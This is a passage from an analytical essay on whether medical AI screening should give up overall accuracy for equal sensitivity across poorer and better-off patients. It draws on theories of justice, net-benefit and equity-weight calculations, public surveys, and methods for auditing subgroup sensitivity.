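In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) make the practical objection that, in the cases they study, hospitals can respond to historic injustice better by other means, such as making specialists cheaper and easier to see, training doctors better and urgently collecting the missing data. If measures like these found 12 more cancers among poorer people, nobody would have to lose anything. However, hospitals and companies can easily promise such measures and not deliver them, and Vandersluis and Savulescu themselves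 want regulation to enforce such promises.

Unequal performance may also discourage people from attending. Tan and Benos (2025), in *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, warn that tools people see as inequitable undermine trust in health care, especially in marginalised communities. *Fairness in AI for healthcare* also lists lost trust among the risks of unfair models. If equal sensitivity raised attendance among poorer people by just 6%, the system would find about four more cancers, enough to make up the loss, although the clinics would need some 33 extra appointments.

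Neither publication measures attendance, and lowering sensitivity for better-off people could also make some of them stay away. If only 1.5% of them did so for this reason, the programme would miss another four cancers. Trust is therefore a good reason to track who attends, but without attendance figures it adds little to the case for accepting lower overall accuracy.

Finally, equal sensitivity could improve later systems. Finding 68 cancers among poorer people instead of 56 gives developers 12 more confirmed cases from the group with the fewest. But this is a slow way to gather data, and developers could collect more cases directly without causing any cancers to be missed.

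Requiring equality might even weaken the incentive to improve. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a firm chooses how accurate to make a system for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and a physician then decides when to use it. The groups differ only in that improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged one. In this model, a rule requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off. In many cases the firm complies by cutting accuracy substantially for the advantaged group and raising it only modestly for the other. If physicians earn money by using the system, they may then also use it where they should not. The paper cites a similar result about lending, in which an overly aggressive fairness rule leads lenders to give loans to people who cannot repay them, which lowers their group's average credit score.

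These results come from a mathematical model, not hospital data, and the rule in the model requires equal accuracy without setting a minimum. Other kinds of pressure work better in the same model. When physicians face a small liability for following a wrong recommendation from an unequal system, they use it less for disadvantaged patients. When the liability is large, the firm starts to invest in accuracy for those patients, and physicians use the system more for them again. Vandersluis and Savulescu see a danger in too little pressure, because a company allowed to sell a product that works only for the majority has less reason to build one that works for everyone.

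### Reasons to refuse the loss

Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen (2025) argued in *NEJM AI* that the ethical use of AI in diagnosis demands a focus on accuracy, not fairness. According to a rebuttal by Tan and Benos, Sabuncu and colleagues want developers to maximize performance within each group, using attributes such as race or sex where these help, instead of equalizing performance between groups. The proposal is attractive because it doesn't make anyone's diagnosis worse to achieve equality between groups. It would still require a better system for poorer patients whenever one was possible.

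Tan and Benos reply that Sabuncu and colleagues never explain how to define the groups. Racial labels cover very different people, and African populations are genetically more diverse than those of any other continent. A low-income Black woman faces several disadvantages at once, which no single label captures. Smaller groups would describe patients better, but they leave fewer cases to learn from and make it easier to identify individuals in the data. These are serious problems, but most of them apply just as much to equal sensitivity, which also requires dividing patients into groups. They do not settle whether anyone should accept a worse diagnosis for the sake of equality.

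The invented programme shows two other weaknesses in Sabuncu and colleagues' proposal to do the best for each group. First, if "accuracy" means overall accuracy, the best system for each group could be one that flags nobody, so the proposal makes sense only with a measure that counts a miss as worse than a false alarm. Second, the groups compete for appointments when these are limited. Finding 90% of the cancers in both groups would take 2,516 appointments, and the proposal gives no way to divide the 2,108 available. The proposal is sound where one group can gain without the other losing, but in those cases it leads to the same choice as levelling up.

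*A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* takes a more moderate position, accepting fairness as a goal but denying that it always means equality, because some differences between groups are clinically justified. One example might be a tumour that is harder for both radiologists and software to see in one group. It therefore makes sense to find out why a gap exists before accepting lower overall accuracy to close it.

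Doctors may object that equalising sensitivity would harm the 16 better-off people whose cancers the programme would no longer find. Ferrante and Echeveste mention a related concern, that levelling down may violate the medical principle of doing no harm. How far that principle applies depends on the starting point. If the programme has not yet chosen its thresholds, better-off people do not yet have a 90% chance of detection to lose, and the choice is between missing 56 cancers and missing 60. Both groups would also do better at 85% sensitivity than with the radiologists alone, who found 75% of cancers among better-off people and 65% among poorer people. The objection is stronger if the programme already finds 90% of cancers among better-off people and would lower that rate. Even then, keeping the present thresholds means missing cancers in 12 poorer people that the programme could have found.

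### The levelling-down objection

The best-known argument against equality as a goal concerns cases in which making people more equal harms some and benefits no one. Parfit directs it at telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, a world in which everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than one in which some people do well. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* gives the example of a world where half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would make it more equal, but many people find it abominable to suggest that this would be an improvement in any respect.

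Levelling down the invented programme to 70% sensitivity would miss 64 more cancers among better-off people and find no more among poorer people. (The 1,176 false alarms it would prevent could make up for the misses only if a miss were less than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and in that case the old threshold was too low for better-off people anyway.)

Temkin defends egalitarianism against the levelling-down objection by attacking the assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He calls this assumption the Slogan and thinks it is false. A wasteful energy policy, for example, can affect which people are later born. Those people may have worse lives than others would have had in their place, but the policy has made none of them worse off, since they would not otherwise exist. Most of us still think the policy made things worse.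 It also seems bad for wicked people to fare better than good people, even if nobody suffers as a result. If the Slogan fails in such cases, unfairness may also be bad without being bad for anyone. Temkin accepts that levelling down then improves a situation in one respect, but he need not recommend it, because he holds that equality is one ideal among several.

Parfit (2012) does not think this last step is enough. In his view, a moral theory has to be right about which facts can make an outcome better, as well as which outcome is best overall. This disagreement matters to philosophers, but it makes very little difference to a hospital because both sides can refuse to level down.

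The objection also leaves the fixed-capacity case open, because 12 poorer people have their cancers found in that case. It refutes the view that equality justifies any loss, but it gives no reason to reject a loss that allows someone else to benefit.

Researchers who oppose levelling down in practice have reasons beyond this thought experiment. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it needlessly harms people where good performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. It can also express contempt. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the decision stand. White residents lost their pools with no gain to Black residents, and the closure made it clear that the city preferred having no pools to having shared ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down wastes an opportunity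 to improve the lives of disadvantaged people, and that few theories of justice support it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in two narrow cases. The first is when one group has an entrenched advantage in competing for limited resources. Prestigious men's teams at American colleges have received far more money than women's teams, and most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level, so some cuts to the men's teams are fair. The second is civil action. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled, as a temporary step towards same-sex marriage. A developer could similarly limit a system's performance for the majority, so that buyers had a commercial reason to demand one that worked for everybody. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that much levelling down in machine learning serves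 such a purpose, because it is usually a by-product of maximising accuracy.

They also say that the first exception does not normally cover goods that one person can enjoy without depriving another, such as sensitivity in cancer screening. The software can examine one more scan at almost no cost, but follow-up appointments may be limited. When they are scarce, groups compete for sensitivity. Mittelstadt and colleagues tolerate a reduction for one group if it is causally necessary to improve results for another, so the fixed-capacity case could pass their test.

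If a hospital withholds a system from everyone until it works equally well for all, the delay can have the same effect as levelling down. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss a University of Cambridge program that predicts how women with breast cancer will respond to different treatments. The researchers used data from almost a million women and left men out, since only one man has breast cancer for every 100 women who do. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this choice, arguing that men lose nothing by it and that making women wait to avoid an inequality would lead to deaths.

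They find the melanoma case harder, because past injustice may partly explain why there are so few images of dark skin. Of the 16,530 images used to train Google's DermAssist, the skin program they discuss, 46 showed the darkest skin type. If such a program would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, they favour releasing it for light-skinned patients alone while researchers urgently collect more data. If it would still help dark-skinned patients overall, they would release it to everyone and publish its sensitivity and specificity for each group. The comparison with the fixed-capacity case is limited, because denying light-skinned patients the program would not help dark-skinned patients, whereas each appointment that a better-off person gives up can go to a poorer one.

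### What the main theories of justice imply

The table applies the main theories to the two ways of equalising sensitivity that make someone worse off.

| Who | What they value | 85% in both groups, same capacity | 70% in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarians | Equality alone | Accept | Accept, as no worse than 85% |
| Pluralist egalitarians | Equality and total benefit | Probably accept | Reject, though they think something is gained |
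| Prioritarians | Benefits, which count for more when they go to the worse off | Accept if a detection in a poorer person counts for at least a third more | Reject |
| Sufficientarians | Enough for everyone | Accept if "enough" is above 70% and at most 85% | Reject, or see no point in it |
| Utilitarians | Total benefit | Reject, unless other benefits make up for four cancers | Reject |

Pluralist egalitarians can treat the two cases differently, for a reason Parfit illustrates with an example. He compares a population in which everyone has a life worth 150 units with two alternatives, one in which half have 199 and half have 200, and another in which half have 101 and half have 200. Strict egalitarians prefer 150 for everyone to both alternatives, and utilitarians prefer both alternatives. Pluralists think that 150 for everyone is worse than 199 and 200, because it lowers the average by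 49.5 units to remove a one-unit gap, but better than 101 and 200, because it removes a 99-unit gap and lowers the average by only half a unit. The fixed-capacity case resembles the second comparison, since it closes a 20-point gap but misses only four more cancers out of 344, whereas levelling down misses 64 more to close the same gap. Parfit concedes that pluralists have no principled way to weigh equality against utility and can only say that a particular decision seems right.

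Sufficientarians similarly have difficulty deciding how much sensitivity is enough. If they set the minimum at 80%, the programme would not need to reach 85%. It could find eight more cancers among poorer people and miss 10 or 11 more among better-off people. A minimum of 65% would require no change, and a minimum of 90% would be impossible to meet without more appointments.

Utilitarians may agree with the others for different reasons. If a miss harms a poorer person twice as much as a better-off person, as in an earlier example, the 12 detections gained among poorer people are worth 24 among better-off people, which is more than the 16 lost.

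An egalitarian who, like Parfit, is concerned with people being equally well off might prefer a test that is more sensitive for poorer people, because a test that works equally well for rich and poor leaves the poor worse off overall. The argument that people have equal claims on a public service therefore supports equal sensitivity better than the belief that inequality is bad in itself does.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, expressed principles like these as formulas based on the average benefit to each group. They proved that, for all of these formulas, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's own aims compare each person's estimated probability with a separate threshold for their group. Supporters of different theories therefore disagree about where the thresholds should be. For some formulas, the best rule picks people *below* a threshold.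 In screening, that could mean following up the people least likely to have cancer, so a hospital should check which patients a fairness formula would select.

The theories can also be combined. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes equality together with a baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. If the baseline for better-off people is their present 90%, the rule also forbids the fixed-capacity change, but a baseline of 80% would allow it.

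### Conditions for accepting a loss

Strict egalitarians would accept almost any loss of overall accuracy to make sensitivity equal across patient groups, while some utilitarians would reject any loss that lowers total welfare. Most other people could accept some loss under certain conditions.

The change must improve the worse-served group's health, not just the measured sensitivity for that group. In the fixed-capacity case, poorer people have 12 more cancers found and 294 more false alarms. They clearly benefit if a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, but they are worse off if it is only 9 times as bad. The detections must also lead to treatment, so poorer people must be able to attend the follow-up scans.

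The loss must also be necessary. The programme has no good reason to miss 16 other people's cancers if it can afford another way to raise sensitivity for poorer people. With 306 more appointments, an increase of about 15%, it could reach 85% sensitivity for poorer people and keep 90% for better-off people. Radiologists could also take a second look at poorer patients' scans that score just below the threshold. Grote and Keeling recommend dividing the work between doctors and algorithms in whatever way produces the best health outcomes, and they count fairness among those outcomes.

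The other group's loss should be small, both for each person and in total, and should not leave that group worse served than the one that gains. For many people, a plausible limit is a fall of five percentage points in sensitivity, with four fewer cancers found overall. If the programme had to miss 60 cancers among better-off people to find 12 among poorer people, only strict egalitarians and those who give very great priority to the worse off would still support it.

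A shortage of appointments or a poor model may be temporary, and lower overall accuracy is justified only while the problem lasts. Vandersluis and Savulescu say hospitals that withhold a system from one group must tell those patients why and when this will change. Better-off patients whose threshold is raised deserve the same explanation.

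## How much accuracy may be given up, and who should decide?

Deciding how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable requires judging how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one cancer, and how much more a benefit should count when it goes to a poorer person. Overall accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed cancer equal weight.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed a better measure, net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They infer the value of a found cancer from the lowest risk at which a patient would accept follow-up, so a 2% threshold again means 49 false alarms per cancer. The formula is:

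net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold, threshold / (1 − threshold), which is 1/49 at 2%. Multiplying the formula by the number of people screened simplifies it to cancers found − w × false alarms. For the invented programme at its shared threshold, that is 344 − 1,764/49 = 308, so the programme does as much good as one that found 308 cancers and raised no false alarms.

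| Option | One cancer worth 49 false alarms | Worth 19 | Worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 308 | 251 | 148 |
| Levelling up (90% in both groups) | 316 | 247 | 120 |
| Levelling down (70% in both groups) | 268 | 249 | 215 |
| Equal sensitivity, same capacity (85%) | 304 | 247 | 144 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | −632 | −1,778 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best option depends on how many false alarms a found cancer is worth, because raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% adds 18.4 false alarms per extra cancer found among better-off people and 24.5 among poorer people. Levelling up does the most good if a found cancer is worth more than 24.5 false alarms (a threshold below 3.9%), and even levelling down would be an improvement if it is worth fewer than 18.4.

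The right ratio depends mostly on what happens after a flag. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a threshold of 2% or 3% as hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin biopsy. Lung screening can also use a low threshold, as long as most flags lead first to another scan.

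### The break-even equity weight

Net benefit gives a detected cancer the same weight whoever has it, so it is lower under equal sensitivity at the same capacity, where poorer people gain 12 detections and better-off people lose 16. An equity weight can reverse this. The gain equals the loss if a detection in a poorer person counts 16/12, or 4/3, times as much as one in a better-off person, and a higher weight favours equal sensitivity. The ratio of 24.5 to 18.4 is also 4/3, because the change moves 294 false alarms from better-off people to poorer people. Dividing these by the 12 detections gained gives 24.5 false alarms per cancer, and dividing them by the 16 lost gives 18.4.

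This calculation treats the two groups' false alarms as cancelling out. But if a poorer person's health counts for more, so should the harm from her false alarms. If finding one cancer is worth 49 false alarms, 294 false alarms cancel the benefit of finding 6 cancers. Poorer people then gain 12 − 6 = 6 and better-off people lose 16 − 6 = 10, so the break-even weight rises to 10/6, or about 1.67. If finding a cancer is worth 30 false alarms, the break-even weight is 2.8. At 24.5, no weight is large enough, because poorer people gain nothing overall. Below that ratio, an equity weight cannot justify levelling up either, because the extra false alarms all go to the group the weight is meant to help.

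### How large a weight does the public want?

Health economists have tried to measure the size of such a weight, whatever moral theory justifies it. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, analysed the answers of 244 people to seven choices between two health programmes. The richest fifth of the population could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Programme A always added seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B always added three years for the richest. It added eight for the poorest in the first choice and fewer in each later one. The point at which a person switched from B to A showed how much total health they would give up for a more equal distribution.

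The median respondent counted a health gain for the poorest fifth six to seven times as much as one for the richest. About 82% would give up some total health to reduce inequality, and only 3% wanted simply to maximise it. One of the two formulas behind these figures is short:

equity weight = (healthy years of richest / healthy years of poorest)^ε

The exponent ε measures aversion to inequality. At zero, everyone counts equally. The median in England was 10.95, and (74/62)^10.95 is about 7.

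Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked Americans similar questions and found a median weight of 6.4 to 7.2, but opinion was much more divided. About 33% favoured gains for the rich, while 41% would give up gains even for the poorest to narrow the gap. Based on the published counts, about 63% of respondents were on the equal-sensitivity side of a weight of 4/3, and 60% on that side of 1.67.

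These answers are not very reliable. Shimamoto and colleagues had to exclude more than half of the 965 people surveyed because their choices were inconsistent. Of the 440 who remained, 286 picked the same programme all seven times, and they may have done so out of conviction or just to finish quickly. Among the 104 people who took longest, the median weight was only about 2.6.

Other methods give less support to large weights. Five of seven British studies in the review *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* found aversion to health inequality between social classes or income groups, but results were more mixed when researchers did not use trade-off questions like Robson's. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, most people wanted health gains spread equally and did not want to give priority by income. That preference fits equal sensitivity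 well, but it gives no reason to give more weight to a poorer person's cancer.

The comparison between richest and poorest also overstates the weight the invented programme needs, because its poorer fifth competes with everyone else, not only the richest. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Skarda, Lomas and Cookson, 2026) gives healthy years for each fifth of English neighbourhoods, ranked by deprivation. With those figures and Robson's ε, the poorest fifth has about three times the average weight of the other four. The weight also depends on how health is measured. With ε at 10, Skarda and colleagues get a weight of 4.8 for the poorest fifth against the richest if they adjust each year for quality of life, and 21.7 if they count only years in good health.

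Nearly all these weights exceed 1.67, but few people would accept what the largest imply. At 49 to 1, a weight of 2 would allow the programme to miss up to 19 cancers among better-off people to find the 12 among poorer people, and a weight of 7 would allow it to miss up to 67. People who strongly favour poorer groups when thinking about life expectancy may not favour them as strongly when deciding whose tumour to find. A weight of 2 or 3 is easier to defend and still justifies the fixed-capacity change.

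### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Standard cost-effectiveness analysis compares a programme's total health gain with its cost, regardless of who benefits. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis also estimates how much health each social group gains from the programme and how much it loses because the money can't be spent on other care. Analysts can also use ε to combine total health and inequality in one number, the equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For two groups of equal size with 62 and 74 healthy years, the average is 68. With Robson's ε, the equivalent is 65.4, so a person with that view would give up to 2.6 years of average health to make the groups equal.

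Robson and colleagues apply the method to two ways of spending the same budget on reminders to attend bowel cancer screening. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality.

| Gain per 100,000 people | Reminder for everyone | Reminder for the poorest |
|---|---|---|
| Total QALYs | 4,000 | 3,850 |
| Equally distributed equivalent (ε = 10.95) | 3,260 | 3,310 |

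The targeted reminder comes out ahead once ε exceeds 8. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment*, an American analysis, notes that the United States has no established value for ε and that earlier work suggested a range of only 0.5 to 3.0. Analysts who used that range would choose the reminder for everyone. The range does not settle the lung screening case, because it gives equity weights of 1.1 to 1.9 with the healthy years that Shimamoto and colleagues assumed for Americans, 58 and 72.

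Official bodies have been cautious about equity weights. Skarda and colleagues report that NICE, which advises on health technologies in England and Wales, announced in 2025 that it would use distributional analysis to measure effects on inequality but would not apply these weights.

### What the weight leaves out

Net benefit and the break-even weight give every detected cancer the same value. But finding a tumour early enough for surgery does far more good than finding one that has already spread, and some tumours would never have caused harm. In their prostate example, Vickers and colleagues count only aggressive cancers as true positives. A lung programme could similarly count only cancers for which earlier treatment would help, if it had the data.

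Survival also depends on the care patients receive after being flagged. If a quarter of the 12 additional poorer patients detected never completed follow-up, only 9 would benefit, and the break-even weight on detections would rise from 1.33 to 1.78. The harm of a false alarm can also differ between patients, since a repeat scan costs more for someone who loses a day's pay.

Correcting for these differences can further harm poorer patients. Vickers and colleagues explain that a more effective treatment justifies a lower threshold. Suppose 1% of patients who take a drug have side effects as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking for patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, it is worth taking for those whose risk is at least 5%. By the same logic, if poorer patients wait longer for surgery and benefit less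 from it, their screening threshold should be higher. The programme would then miss more of their cancers because their treatment was worse. A hospital that finds such a difference should shorten the wait before changing the threshold.

### Rules that do not weigh

Two simpler rules do not need an equity weight. One chooses the option that gives the worst-served group the best result. The other, proposed by Mittelstadt and colleagues, guarantees every group a minimum sensitivity. The table compares both rules with using an equity weight, assuming that the clinics can follow up only 2,108 people, a found cancer is worth 49 false alarms, and sensitivity stays between 70% and 90%.

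| Rule | Sensitivity, better-off | Sensitivity, poorer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most net benefit, everyone counts equally | 90% | 70% | 344 |
| Most net benefit, equity weight of 2 | 83% | 90% | 339 |
| Best sensitivity for the worst-served group | 85% | 85% | 340 |
| At least 80% in each group, then most net benefit | 87% | 80% | 341 |

With a weight of 2, the programme goes past equal sensitivity and leaves better-off people with the lower sensitivity. Each appointment moved to a poorer person is worth more than the one a better-off person loses, so there is no reason to stop at 85%. Real ROC curves bend, so the change would probably be less abrupt. An equity weight supports helping poorer people, but equal sensitivity needs a further argument, such as the equal claims of people with the same disease.

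Prioritising the worst-served group leads directly to equal sensitivity here, but it ignores how many people lose and how much they lose. Without a limit on appointments, it would mean flagging everyone, so someone would still have to judge how many false alarms are acceptable.

A guaranteed minimum is the easiest of these rules to explain to patients, but someone has to choose it. Between 70% and 85%, each extra percentage point of sensitivity for poorer people means finding 0.8 more cancers among them and missing about 1.05 more among better-off people. Raising the minimum from 80% to 85% therefore means finding four more cancers in the first group and missing about five more in the second. The committee that picks the minimum is deciding how much each group's missed cancers matter, even if it never states a weight.

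### What patients and the public choose

Surveys about medical AI show some willingness to trade accuracy for equality, within limits. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, gave 1,975 Americans a series of choices between a more accurate algorithm that put one group at a disadvantage and a less accurate one that affected groups equally. In the healthcare cases, people chose the equal algorithm 51.9% of the time. Across healthcare, lending and insurance, the size of the loss mattered most:

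| Loss of accuracy | Chose the equal algorithm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 65% |
| 10 points | 56% |
| 20 points | 39% |

Support for equality rose from 47% to 61% as the disadvantage grew from 5% to 20%. An estimated 66% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans chose equality. Whether the resource was scarce made no difference to support, although in the invented programme, whether anyone has to lose a detection depends on scarcity.

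Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, offered people three skin cancer algorithms:

| Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality than when the algorithms predicted the severity of flu. This is weaker evidence against equality than it seems, because the perfectly equal algorithm is worse for both women and men, and someone who rejects it may object only to levelling down. Mourali and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction, where severe consequences raised support for the equal algorithm by three points.

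In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of skin cancer algorithms with equal overall accuracy and asked which was more discriminatory. For 73% of participants, the choices best matched equal flagging rates, and nobody's choices clearly matched equal sensitivity. Participants may have looked only at the predictions, since checking who was really sick takes more effort. When the researchers did the calculations for participants in a small follow-up, the choices of 9 out of 20 people still matched equal flagging rates. The participants were online workers, younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

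Two surveys asked about the data behind an AI system, which is only indirectly related to equal sensitivity. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 802 Australians eligible for breast screening. On average, having an AI that represented all women rather than about half mattered as much to them as having one that outperformed an extra 10% of radiologists. But 40% put accuracy above everything else. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 Americans to choose between visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if they were told the training data were representative than if they were told nothing about the data. Telling them the data came mostly from white, male and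 wealthy patients made no difference compared with telling them nothing, perhaps because people already assume the data are skewed.

None of these surveys asked whether finding 12 more cancers among poorer people is worth missing 16 among better-off people, which is the choice in the invented programme. A useful survey would ask that question. These surveys describe performance as accuracy or misclassification, and on those measures the programme's *better-off* group is at a disadvantage.

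### Who should decide

How many false alarms are worth accepting to find one cancer is partly a personal matter, because the same patient risks both a missed cancer and a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues describe a parent of young children who wants any lethal cancer found early, and an older patient who would avoid an invasive procedure unless the risk was high. The people who run a screening programme must set its threshold before they know these preferences, but a flagged patient can still choose between a biopsy and another scan. No individual patient or doctor should set the equity weight alone, however, because it determines what one patient loses so that another can gain.

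Developers often set the trade-off between accuracy and equal sensitivity without saying so, by selling software with a fixed threshold. They know how their model performs, but they don't know how many appointments a hospital can offer, and they have a commercial reason to prefer the threshold with the most impressive results. They should supply each group's sensitivity and false alarm rate at several thresholds and leave the choice to others.

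Hospitals know their capacity and which patients return for follow-up. But if each hospital decided how much accuracy to give up for equal sensitivity, a poorer person's chance of having her cancer found would depend on where she lived. A hospital that earns more from well-insured patients would also have a financial interest in the decision.

A national regulator or public insurer can apply one weight everywhere and publish its reasons. Bracic and colleagues found that approval by the FDA or certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prominent American hospital group, each made people 11 points more likely to choose a visit, compared with 8 for certification by a local hospital. That suggests slightly more trust in national bodies, though the question was about approving a product rather than dividing benefits between patients. National bodies also face political pressure, as the dispute over race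 in the American cervical screening recommendation shows.

The people affected should shape the decision, and a survey is a weak way to involve them. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had nothing at stake and might have chosen differently if the algorithm could have been used on them. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* suggests deliberative exercises as another way to set the weight. In a citizens' jury, for example, members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. The review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a British citizens' jury study in which 86% to 92% of participants preferred a more accurate medical system to a more explainable one. In a survey of skin patients, however, explainability ranked above accuracy. The difference may be because the jury had to choose between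 the two.

The most defensible arrangement is for a national body to set a range for the weight after such a jury has met, and for hospitals to choose thresholds within that range to suit their capacity. Poorer people should be well represented on the jury, because they would get the extra false alarms as well as the extra detections.

Whoever decides should do so openly and without altering the risk scores. Coots and colleagues make this point about kidney transplants. Policymakers may want more equal access for Black patients, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker White one. But pursuing this with an equation that underestimates Black patients' kidney function could also lead doctors to overtreat them. A lung programme that wants to find more cancers among poorer people should likewise lower the threshold for them rather than inflate their scores, so that a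 patient with a 1.5% risk can learn that figure before she agrees to a biopsy.

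## How can a hospital or regulator check for equal sensitivity?

A check for equal sensitivity compares the share of cancers that a system finds in each group of patients. The arithmetic is simple. Most of the work lies in finding out who had cancer, gathering enough cases and ruling out other explanations for a gap. An auditor at a hospital or regulator can proceed in this order:

1. Fix the clinical use and the threshold.
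2. Choose the groups, including combined ones such as poorer women.
3. Settle the reference standard and apply it in the same way to every group.
4. Calculate each group's sensitivity and false alarm rate, with confidence intervals.
5. Look for differences in scanner, type of image, stage of disease or hospital that could explain a gap.
6. Decide whether the gap is acceptable.
7. Repeat the check once the system is in use.

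### The threshold and the groups

The auditor should test the system at the threshold the hospital will use, and fix that threshold before seeing any results. In the lung CT study, Venkadesh21's gap between White and Black participants was 30 percentage points at one threshold and 8 at another, so an auditor who chose the threshold afterwards could report either gap. Radiology experts recommend that researchers and software vendors state their thresholds, according to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*. If a radiologist will read every scan alongside the software, the auditor should test the two together, but software used to select scans that no radiologist reads should be tested alone.

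Choosing the groups in advance stops an auditor from searching through dozens of groups for ones that show a gap, or ones that don't. The list should include combined groups, such as Black women. Roller and colleagues scored their model for predicting deaths in intensive care on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value across all thresholds. The model scored 0.61 for all patients, 0.57 for women and 0.45 for Black patients, but only 0.36 for Black women.

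An audit should also treat patients with missing information as a separate group. In the same paper, a German model for sorting emergency patients recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but 67% among patients whose age was not recorded. Excluding incomplete records would have removed some of the patients for whom the model performed worst.

### Who really had cancer?

In ordinary practice, only the people whom the system flags get more scans and perhaps a biopsy. If the auditor counts only the cancers confirmed this way, every missed cancer drops out of the calculation and sensitivity appears to be 100% in every group. Statisticians call this verification bias.

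Doctors find some missed cancers later, when the patient develops symptoms or returns for another scan. This is more likely for people who see a doctor regularly. Suppose that in the invented programme, doctors find three-quarters of the missed cancers among better-off people in time for the audit, but only a quarter of those among poorer people.

| | Better-off | Poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the system found | 288 | 56 |
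| Cancers it missed | 32 | 24 |
| Misses that come to light | 24 | 6 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Measured sensitivity | 92% | 90% |

The true gap is 20 points, but the measured gap is 2. Testing more people would not correct the error, because it comes from who gets a diagnosis, not from chance.

The most practical remedy is a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from all the hospitals in a region or country. The auditor links everyone screened, flagged or not, to the registry and counts a cancer diagnosed within a set period after an unflagged scan as a miss. One year will leave out slow-growing tumours and five years will include some that did not exist at the time of the scan, so it is sensible to calculate sensitivity for several periods. If measured sensitivity keeps falling for poorer people as the period lengthens, but not for better-off people, the shorter periods left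 out misses among poorer people because their cancers were diagnosed late.

Registries miss cancers that are never diagnosed, though death certificates will reveal a few of these. The auditor could also invite a random sample of unflagged people for further tests, but this is inefficient when cancer is rare. In the invented programme, 24 of the 3,748 unflagged poorer people have cancer, so a 10% sample would contain two or three cases. The auditor would do better to sample more heavily among people who scored just below the threshold and then weight the results to correct for this.

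### How many cancers are enough?

Only people with cancer count towards sensitivity, so a study can be large and still say little about it. To measure a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about this many cancers in the group:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

If sensitivity in a patient group is about 80%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 cancers. At 2% prevalence, the programme would have to screen about 12,300 people from that group to find that many. A margin of 10 points would require a quarter as many people.

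The lung CT study had 28 cancer scans from Black participants. Even if each scan came from a different person, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The scans may well have come from fewer than 28 people, since Gaur and colleagues took their 5,911 scans from 3,492 participants. The invented programme had 80 cancers among poorer people, so its measured sensitivity of 70% has a smaller margin of about 10 points. The 20-point gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 31 points.

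Detecting a gap requires a different calculation, because both groups' figures are uncertain. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the number of patients with the disease needed in each of two equally large groups:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

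Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and p is their average. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The table applies the formula to lung screening at 2% prevalence.

| True sensitivities | Cancers needed in each group | People screened in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 3,100 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 9,950 |
| 90% and 85% | 685 | 34,250 |

Few hospitals could detect a 5-point gap on their own. Walston and colleagues suggest that a hospital without enough local data also test the product on a large enough shared benchmark dataset. A regulator can require manufacturers to pool results from many hospitals.

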